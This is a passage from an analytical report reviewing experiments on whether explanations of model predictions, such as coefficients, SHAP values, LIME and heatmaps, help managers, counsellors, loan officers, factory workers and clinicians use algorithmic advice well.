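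In the first experiment, some participants saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Some saw the coefficients and others only the prediction. The rounded predictions were the same in all four versions. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten apartments were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

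People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. They didn't follow it significantly more closely than other participants followed their models, although doing so would have helped because the model's estimates were more accurate than people's own. On the two unusual apartments, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes less than those who saw only the prediction.

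The second experiment reduced the prices to typical American levels, with much the same results. The third asked people for an estimate before they saw the model, which allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1.05 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.25. A weight of 1 means accepting the prediction completely. The weights hardly differed between the readable two-feature model and the unreadable eight-feature one. But people who saw the coefficients corrected the predictions for unusual apartments better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had looked at the apartment before the formula could distract them.

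The fourth experiment tested this idea by adding a note to some screens that pointed out the unusual apartments. With the note, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that people had been overloaded with information. In an unplanned analysis of the earlier data, they also found that people who saw all eight coefficients had done worst on several measures.

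People did not follow a model more because they could read it, either at Tapestry or in the apartment experiments. The allocators at Tapestry had theories about demand from their work, and they used the formula to defend those theories and reject good recommendations. The participants in the apartment experiments accepted bad recommendations. They were recruited online, probably had few theories about how bathrooms affect an apartment's price, and were busy reading coefficients. A company that introduces a readable model might find that its experienced staff reject good recommendations and its new staff accept bad ones.

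### Ordering bread for thirty days

Most managers make the same kind of decision repeatedly and learn the result each time. Altintas and colleagues studied this with 609 people recruited online, who played the manager of a bread shop. Each day they ordered loaves without knowing the demand, and they lost money on unsold bread.

In this type of problem, the best order often looks like a mistake. If a loaf costs $1 and sells for $4 (invented prices), the shop loses $3 of profit on each missed sale and $1 on each leftover loaf, so it should order enough to meet demand on 75% of days. Half the participants faced demand anywhere between 50 and 950 loaves, for which the best order is 725. Bread is then left over on three days out of four, and a manager who looks at yesterday's sales will think 725 was too high. But ordering 725 earns an average of $1,162.50 a day, compared with $1,050 for ordering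 the average demand of 500. For the other participants, demand varied only between 450 and 550, and the best order earns less than 1% more than ordering 500.

Participants worked alone for five days and then with an algorithm for thirty. With the algorithm, they entered their own order, saw the algorithm's and chose one of the two. These groups all used the same algorithm but received different information about it. A control group had no algorithm.

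| Information about the algorithm | Days on which people chose its order | Trust at the end (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| General information only | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why it makes its recommendations | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How it calculates them, step by step | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both why and how | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Its running profit next to the participant's own | 48.2% | 4.84 |

Describing the calculation lowered adherence, whether or not participants also received the reasons. Altintas and colleagues call both differences from the first group significant, although the one for the calculation alone (p = 0.074) is above the usual 0.05 threshold. They infer from participants' comments that people who could work out the recommendation believed they could improve on it, and they call this computational overconfidence. However, only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm. Following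 it throughout would have raised the average profit by about 3% when demand was steady and 27% when demand varied widely.

This supports the Tapestry interviews, and the design rules out two of the rival explanations for what they found, because every group got the same algorithm and nobody's colleagues had built it. The step-by-step description had its largest apparent effect when demand was steady and ignoring the algorithm did little harm. Adherence was then 29.9%, compared with 40.1% for people with general information. The description of both reasons and calculation did more harm, because adherence was lower when demand varied widely. People who had it followed the algorithm on 37.8% of those days, compared with 50.1% for those with general information.

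The effect may not last, however. In the regression that allows for trends, the group with both descriptions was roughly 15 points behind the general-information group at the start of the thirty days but only about 5 points behind at the end, apparently because people learned from the results. Tapestry's allocators had presumably used the weighted average for longer than thirty days and were still overruling it, but a shop's results are much harder to interpret than a game's.

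Reported trust is a poor measure of whether people follow an algorithm. People with both descriptions reported more trust than those with general information but followed the algorithm less. Participants whose demand varied widely trusted it a point less than the others, yet they chose its order more often (48.3% against 37.5%). This gap was nearly 30 percentage points at first but had disappeared by the end of the thirty days. Altintas and colleagues think that people judged the algorithm by how well it predicted the next day's demand, although its purpose was to maximise profit over time.

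They recommend showing the algorithm's profit beside the manager's own. That clearly raised trust, but adherence was only 3 points higher than with general information, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also recruited many of the people in that group four months after the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) also reports that adherence fell in an experiment where participants set prices repeatedly. A company that measures adherence in the first month may therefore overestimate later adherence. Between 45% and 86% of participants used an algorithm, depending on the stage and version of the experiment. Use was higher when the algorithm only recommended a price than when participants handed the decision over to it.

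### When following the model pays

All of these figures treat adherence as desirable, which it is only where the model is better than the manager. If *s* is the share of recommendations that staff overrule, the average result is

$$\text{result} = \text{result of the model alone} + s \cdot d$$

where *d* is the average difference that the overruling makes in those cases. If *d* is negative, as it apparently was at Tapestry and for most of the bread managers, the company gains when its staff follow the model more. For the two odd apartments *d* would have been positive, and people changed the predictions too little. An explanation is useful if it helps people overrule the model in the right cases, and a higher or lower *s* doesn't show whether it has.

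In some organisations, managers do better than an algorithm. Ferreira and Cermeño León (*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, 2026) ran a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either managers or an algorithm drew up each analyst's list of cases. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm. The managers evidently knew something about the cases or the analysts that the algorithm didn't use.

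Staff can also improve on a good model's recommendations. In an experiment on hiring decisions, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) found that people were right about 70% of the time alone and 76% with an algorithm trained to predict the outcome, the same as if they had always followed it. With algorithms designed to complement people's judgement, participants tended to do better when they deviated from the recommendations.

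In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury argue that experience helps people recognise inaccurate predictions but also makes them more averse to accurate advice. They therefore expect people with moderate experience to do best with an algorithm.

To measure *d*, a company has to ignore some of the changes that staff make, because it can't learn from its ordinary records what would have happened if the allocator had accepted the recommendation. Tapestry could send the model's quantity in a random tenth of the cases where allocators overrule it, and compare stockouts and sales with those in the rest. The comparison would also show which products the allocators judge better than the model.

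## Job counsellors, loan officers and pooled experiments: whether explanations change choices

Tapestry's allocators saw either a whole formula or no explanation. Most managers get a prediction with a short list of important features next to it. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, studied such lists among job counsellors in one EU country. They randomly chose three of six job centres to receive the lists and followed the counsellors' decisions for nine months.

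When people register as unemployed, a counsellor has to judge their risk of being out of work for a year or more. Wan and colleagues trained a gradient boosting model to predict this. Counsellors saw the model's probability and a label of low, medium or high risk, which they could keep or replace. The 77 counsellors in the control group saw nothing else, while the other 79 also saw six features chosen by their SHAP values. For a high-risk label, these were the six that raised the probability most. In December 2021, the researchers checked who had stayed unemployed.

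### A degree as a reason for high risk

Wan and colleagues used the control group to find out where counsellors and the model disagreed. The model tended to give college-educated people a higher risk of long-term unemployment. The counsellors tended to lower the risk label for the same people, apparently because they believed that a degree protects against it.

In an analysis of 5,728 high-risk labels, counsellors given explanations made the right final assessment less often than the control group. The gap was 3.5 percentage points when the list of features left out college education and 13.9 points when the list included it. For the control group, the researchers worked out which lists would have included college education.

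Counsellors in both groups recorded each person's details at registration, so they already knew who had a degree without the list. Wan and colleagues think the list drew attention to the feature the counsellors disagreed with and away from the others. Suppose a graduate over 56 receives a social integration subsidy. In a simplified version of the model, the subsidy has about nine times the weight of the degree, but a counsellor focused on disagreeing about the degree may hardly consider the subsidy.

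Nobody measured the counsellors' attention, though. They may instead have concluded that a model that counts a degree against people is unreliable, and ignored everything else it showed them. Moving the degree further down the list might help with attention but not with distrust, because counsellors would still need to know why the model associates degrees with long unemployment. Perhaps graduates wait longer for a suitable job, but the list could not show that, and the counsellors never learned which of their earlier assessments had been right.

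Most of the loss in accuracy occurred when counsellors changed the label. The table adds up the paper's regression coefficients to show how much more or less often counsellors with explanations were right than those without.

| | Counsellor kept the high-risk label | Counsellor changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Degree not on the list | −2.4 points | +2.3 points |
| Degree on the list | −7.3 points | −19.2 points |

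The columns should be read with some caution because the explanations may have influenced which labels counsellors changed. Counsellors who kept a high-risk label when the degree was on the list were about 0.17 points more confident than the control group on a five-point scale, but no more accurate.

The small number of job centres is a more serious weakness. Wan and colleagues report the effect of showing the degree as significant at the 0.1% level, apparently treating the 5,728 decisions as independent. But they assigned explanations to centres, and there are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a test based on that assignment could not give a p-value below 0.05, however large the difference. One centre with unusual habits or an unusual local job market could account for much of the result.

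### Loan officers who chose not to look

Unlike the counsellors, participants in Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026) could choose whether to see an explanation. The 2,512 participants, recruited online according to Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They decided on real loans of $10,000 for two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had classed as low risk and the other as high risk. According to Chan's registration of the study, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), they could approve one loan or both, but Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes a single loan to allocate between the two.

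Some participants were paid the same whatever happened to the loan, while others earned a bonus if the borrower repaid. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could. Those who could earn the bonus were more likely than the others to look at the score and less likely to look at the explanation. In a version that drew attention to checking for fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often.

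Participants with the bonus seem to have preferred not to know that the profitable choice might be discriminatory. They were not avoiding extra reading, because the gap between the two pay conditions almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details. Participants who did see that the AI had marked down non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation.

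This is one of the few experiments in which an explanation clearly changed what people did for a good reason. Whether it improved their decisions depends on the standard, since overriding the model probably cost the lender money. If a lender pays its staff for repayments, relies on them to notice discrimination and shows explanations only when they click a button, it will miss cases, because the staff with the most reason to avoid the explanations can choose not to see them.

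A second experiment removed the conflict over fairness and measured how much people would pay for an explanation. The AI had labelled a loan as high risk, and the explanation would reveal whether the reason was the borrower's two-year gap in employment. After naming a price, participants learned for free that the borrower had spent the two years earning a professional certificate, and then priced the explanation again.

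The free information makes the explanation more valuable. Suppose, for example, that the lender earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $4,000 on one that is not. The label has two equally likely causes, the gap or heavy debts, and either normally means a 30% risk of default. At that risk, a loan loses $500 on average, so the officer rejects it whatever the explanation says, and the explanation has no value. Once the officer knows about the certificate, the risk is only 10% if the gap was the cause, and the loan earns $500 on average. If debts were the cause, it still loses $500. The explanation lets the officer approve only the gap cases, for an average gain of $250 per application. Without it, the officer can't tell the cases apart and breaks even at best.

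Participants' price instead fell by 25.6% after they learned about the certificate. It rose only when Chan led them through the reasoning, and then by 23.7%. Participants apparently felt they now knew enough about the borrower and overlooked that they still didn't know how the model had treated the gap.

This benefit is different from understanding the model better. The explanation helps because the officer knows something the model doesn't, and a manager who never considers what they know that the model doesn't gets little from it. Employees would therefore need some training in what an explanation is for, and a company can't judge the value of explanations by how many people ask for them.

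Chan's participants were not professional lenders. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) summarises a field experiment by Tian Lu with loan officers. The officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. This encouragement was not an explanation, and it may be cheaper to provide than one.

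### Counting a feature twice

Explanations can also change how people use the rest of the information in front of them. In Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz's *Expl(AI)ned* (2023), 607 people decided whether to lend strangers 10 units of play money, which could be converted into real pay. Lenders doubled their money if the borrower repaid and lost all of it otherwise. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. They made ten decisions alone and then twenty with an AI's prediction, and half the participants also saw a LIME explanation of each prediction. At the end, they decided about the first ten borrowers again, without the AI's help.

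| Share of decisions that were right | Alone | With the AI | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Participants who saw explanations did worse than those who saw only predictions, and worse than they had done on their own. They did worse mainly on the most competitive borrowers. Participants already distrusted such borrowers, and LIME showed that competitiveness lowered the predicted chance of repayment. When the AI nevertheless predicted that one of these borrowers would repay, participants with explanations refused the loan 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those without. Participants with explanations decided correctly in 53.5% of these cases, and those without in 78.9%.

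They seem to have counted competitiveness twice. If a trait lowers a prediction by 15 points to 60%, the 60% already includes that reduction. Someone who reads the bar for competitiveness as a new reason for doubt subtracts the points again. A retention manager could make the same mistake with a customer whose score is low despite a large positive SHAP value for the monthly contract, and send an offer the score doesn't justify.

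The explanations also had a lasting effect. In the final round, participants who had seen them still gave much more weight to competitiveness and patience than at the start. They had initially relied most on agreeableness, which LIME showed to be nearly irrelevant. They gave it less weight while the explanations were on the screen, then went back to relying on it. The effect therefore lasted only where the explanations confirmed what participants already believed.

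In a second study, 153 German property professionals stated how much a balcony, the city and the local share of Green voters add to an apartment's asking price. Each then estimated prices with no help, with a prediction, or with a prediction and SHAP values. Afterwards, those who had seen SHAP values changed their estimates of these contributions by 299 euros per square metre on average, compared with about 165 in each of the other groups. The SHAP group moved about 50% further towards a SHAP value that matched the direction of their own belief than towards one that contradicted it. This difference did not appear for beliefs they were unsure about.

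Professionals do learn from SHAP values, but they learn about the model. Ragodos and colleagues showed with simulated data that these values can get even the direction of a relationship wrong. A manager who has looked at a SHAP chart every week for a year may hold firm views about customers that come from correlations in old records, and may apply those views to decisions that don't involve the model.

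Disagreement between a person and a model can also be useful. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) let people decide whether to do a task themselves or hand it to an AI. Participants who had first seen an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability better and delegated more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when the AI's logic differed from their own, which made them less overconfident.

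The counsellors reacted to disagreement in the opposite way, perhaps because of when it arose. Von Zahn and colleagues' participants saw the model's general logic before they chose who should do the task. The counsellors encountered the disagreement in the middle of a case, when they had a real person in front of them and could change the label at once. A company could follow the experiment's order by discussing a global explanation with its staff before they start using the model.

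### The pooled result

Single experiments can support almost any view of explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study had a control group and measured how often people chose correctly between two options, such as whether a review is genuine or fake.

Haag expresses the effects in standard deviations because the tasks differ in difficulty. People with a prediction and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no support, enough to move an average participant to about the 70th percentile of the unsupported group. They did 0.09 standard deviations better than people with the prediction alone, enough to move an average participant to about the 54th percentile of that group. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the explanation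 adds roughly one correct decision per hundred.

Even this may be too generous. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or from excluding participants after the fact.

| Risk of bias | Extra gain from the explanation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain is 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. In the comparison with no support, however, the more careful studies found the larger gains. This makes sense if most of the gain comes from the prediction rather than the explanation.

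The type of explanation made no clear difference. The estimated gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the interval for counterfactuals, −0.26 to 0.21, is too wide to rank the three. These results give little evidence that managers can fix a disappointing SHAP display by switching to counterfactuals, at least for tasks of this kind.

Explanations seem to have produced a small gain in the great majority of experiments, and large effects in either direction are the exceptions. When Haag removed the five most extreme of 68 comparisons, most of the variation between studies disappeared and the gain stayed at 0.10. He draws a slightly different conclusion, that the effect depends heavily on the circumstances.

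### Explanations that experts can check

The strongest positive result comes from a Siemens factory in Zug. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which shares three researchers with the Hitachi ABB study, tested 48 experienced workers on finding faulty circuit boards among 200 images. An AI gave each board a quality score. About half the workers also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the image that the AI flagged as possibly defective.

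Workers with heatmaps reached a balanced accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 88.6% for those with only the score. Balanced accuracy gives good and faulty boards equal weight. The AI alone reached 95.6%, so the workers without heatmaps made its results worse. The heatmaps did not slow the workers down.

Heatmaps helped workers accept more of the AI's correct predictions (98.6%, against 93.5% without heatmaps) and overrule more of its wrong ones (96.9%, against 86.4%). The second comparison is based on very few boards, because the AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 images. By that count, workers with heatmaps overruled about 126 of 130 wrong predictions and the others about 95 of 110.

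In a parallel experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but only because they accepted more of the AI's correct predictions (82.1% with heatmaps, 72.4% without). They also overruled fewer of its wrong predictions (50.8% with heatmaps, 57.7% without). The heatmaps made the radiologists follow the AI more closely, which improved their accuracy because the AI was usually right.

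Heatmaps helped factory workers catch the AI's errors because the workers could check them against the board. If a heatmap marked a spot where the component was in place, the worker knew the AI was wrong, and a reference image of a faultless board made the check easy. Radiologists were less able to do this because a lesion is harder to confirm by eye. The SHAP list misled the counsellors because they could not check it at all. Meeting a jobseeker does not show whether a degree prolongs unemployment. Most SHAP charts that managers see can't be checked this way either. The chip factory was an exception because engineers could inspect the machines that the SHAP values pointed to.

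### Persuasive even when wrong

An explanation that nobody can check may simply make the prediction more convincing. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Khanna and colleagues say the explanations were equally persuasive in both cases.

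The AI was right in 73% of cases, so the explanations helped on average, by 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or about 3.3 points. On these figures, they would do harm on average only if the AI were right less than 44% of the time. But the calculation counts every mistake equally. If a wrong diagnosis that the AI suggested does four times as much harm as one the AI would have prevented, the explanations do more harm than good on average.

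*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) examines how this persuasion works. Its 200 participants classified twelve cars as worth more or less than $15,000, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. About half also saw SHAP values. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of the input data to produce clear mistakes. They focused on cases where a participant switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

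They found two opposing effects. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent gave up fewer right answers. But explanations also made the AI seem more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people who saw it that way gave up more right answers. No comparable pattern appeared when the AI was right and the participant had been wrong. The experiment randomised only the explanations. Participants reported their trust and sense of responsibility in a survey afterwards, so the links between those reports and their answers are correlations. Following the AI on most cars might well lead someone to rate it as competent afterwards.

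The shift of responsibility is plausible in companies too, where employees can cite a chart of reasons if a decision goes wrong. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports a related result from a task closer to management, in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. Recommendations with explanations may have led to worse decisions than those without.

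### Agreeing with a prediction and choosing an action

In nearly all these experiments, a person sees one case and the model's answer, then gives a final answer, which the researchers compare with the truth. An explanation can improve accuracy only by showing the person when to accept the model's answer and when to reject it. This is a reasonable test for inspecting circuit boards, where finding the defect is the job, but a poor one for most of the decisions that managers make.

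When a lender rejects an applicant, there is no loan to default on, so the main unknown is the risk of default, and an officer who judges that risk better will make better loans. With a training course or a retention offer, the main unknown is the uplift, meaning how much the course or offer changes the outcome. Job counsellors could therefore have labelled every unemployed person correctly and still not known whom to send on a course.

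The counsellors could only keep or change a label. Nobody recorded whether those who saw explanations then offered different courses, or whether those courses worked better. Haag's pooled result has the same limit, because he included only studies in which the choices had right and wrong answers.

The experiments also concern single cases, often decided in seconds; the factory workers took about five seconds per board. A manager who sets a rule for ten thousand customers has days to think and can ask colleagues or run a small trial, so the findings about distraction may matter less. But if the manager misreads an explanation, the mistake affects all ten thousand customers. Extra time may also help managers tell better stories rather than make better decisions, as it apparently did for the allocators who argued with the sales figures.

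A company with data from a randomised trial could test fairly cheaply whether explanations improve managers' decisions. Zhang's retailer, for example, can use its coupon trial to estimate the profit of any mailing rule. It could give fifty marketing managers the same customer data and model predictions, show half of them SHAP values as well, and ask each for one rule about whom to mail. It could then compare the average profit of the two groups' rules. A third group could see SHAP values for the estimated uplift instead of the predicted sales, which would show whether explaining the uplift model, the right one for this decision, helps more.
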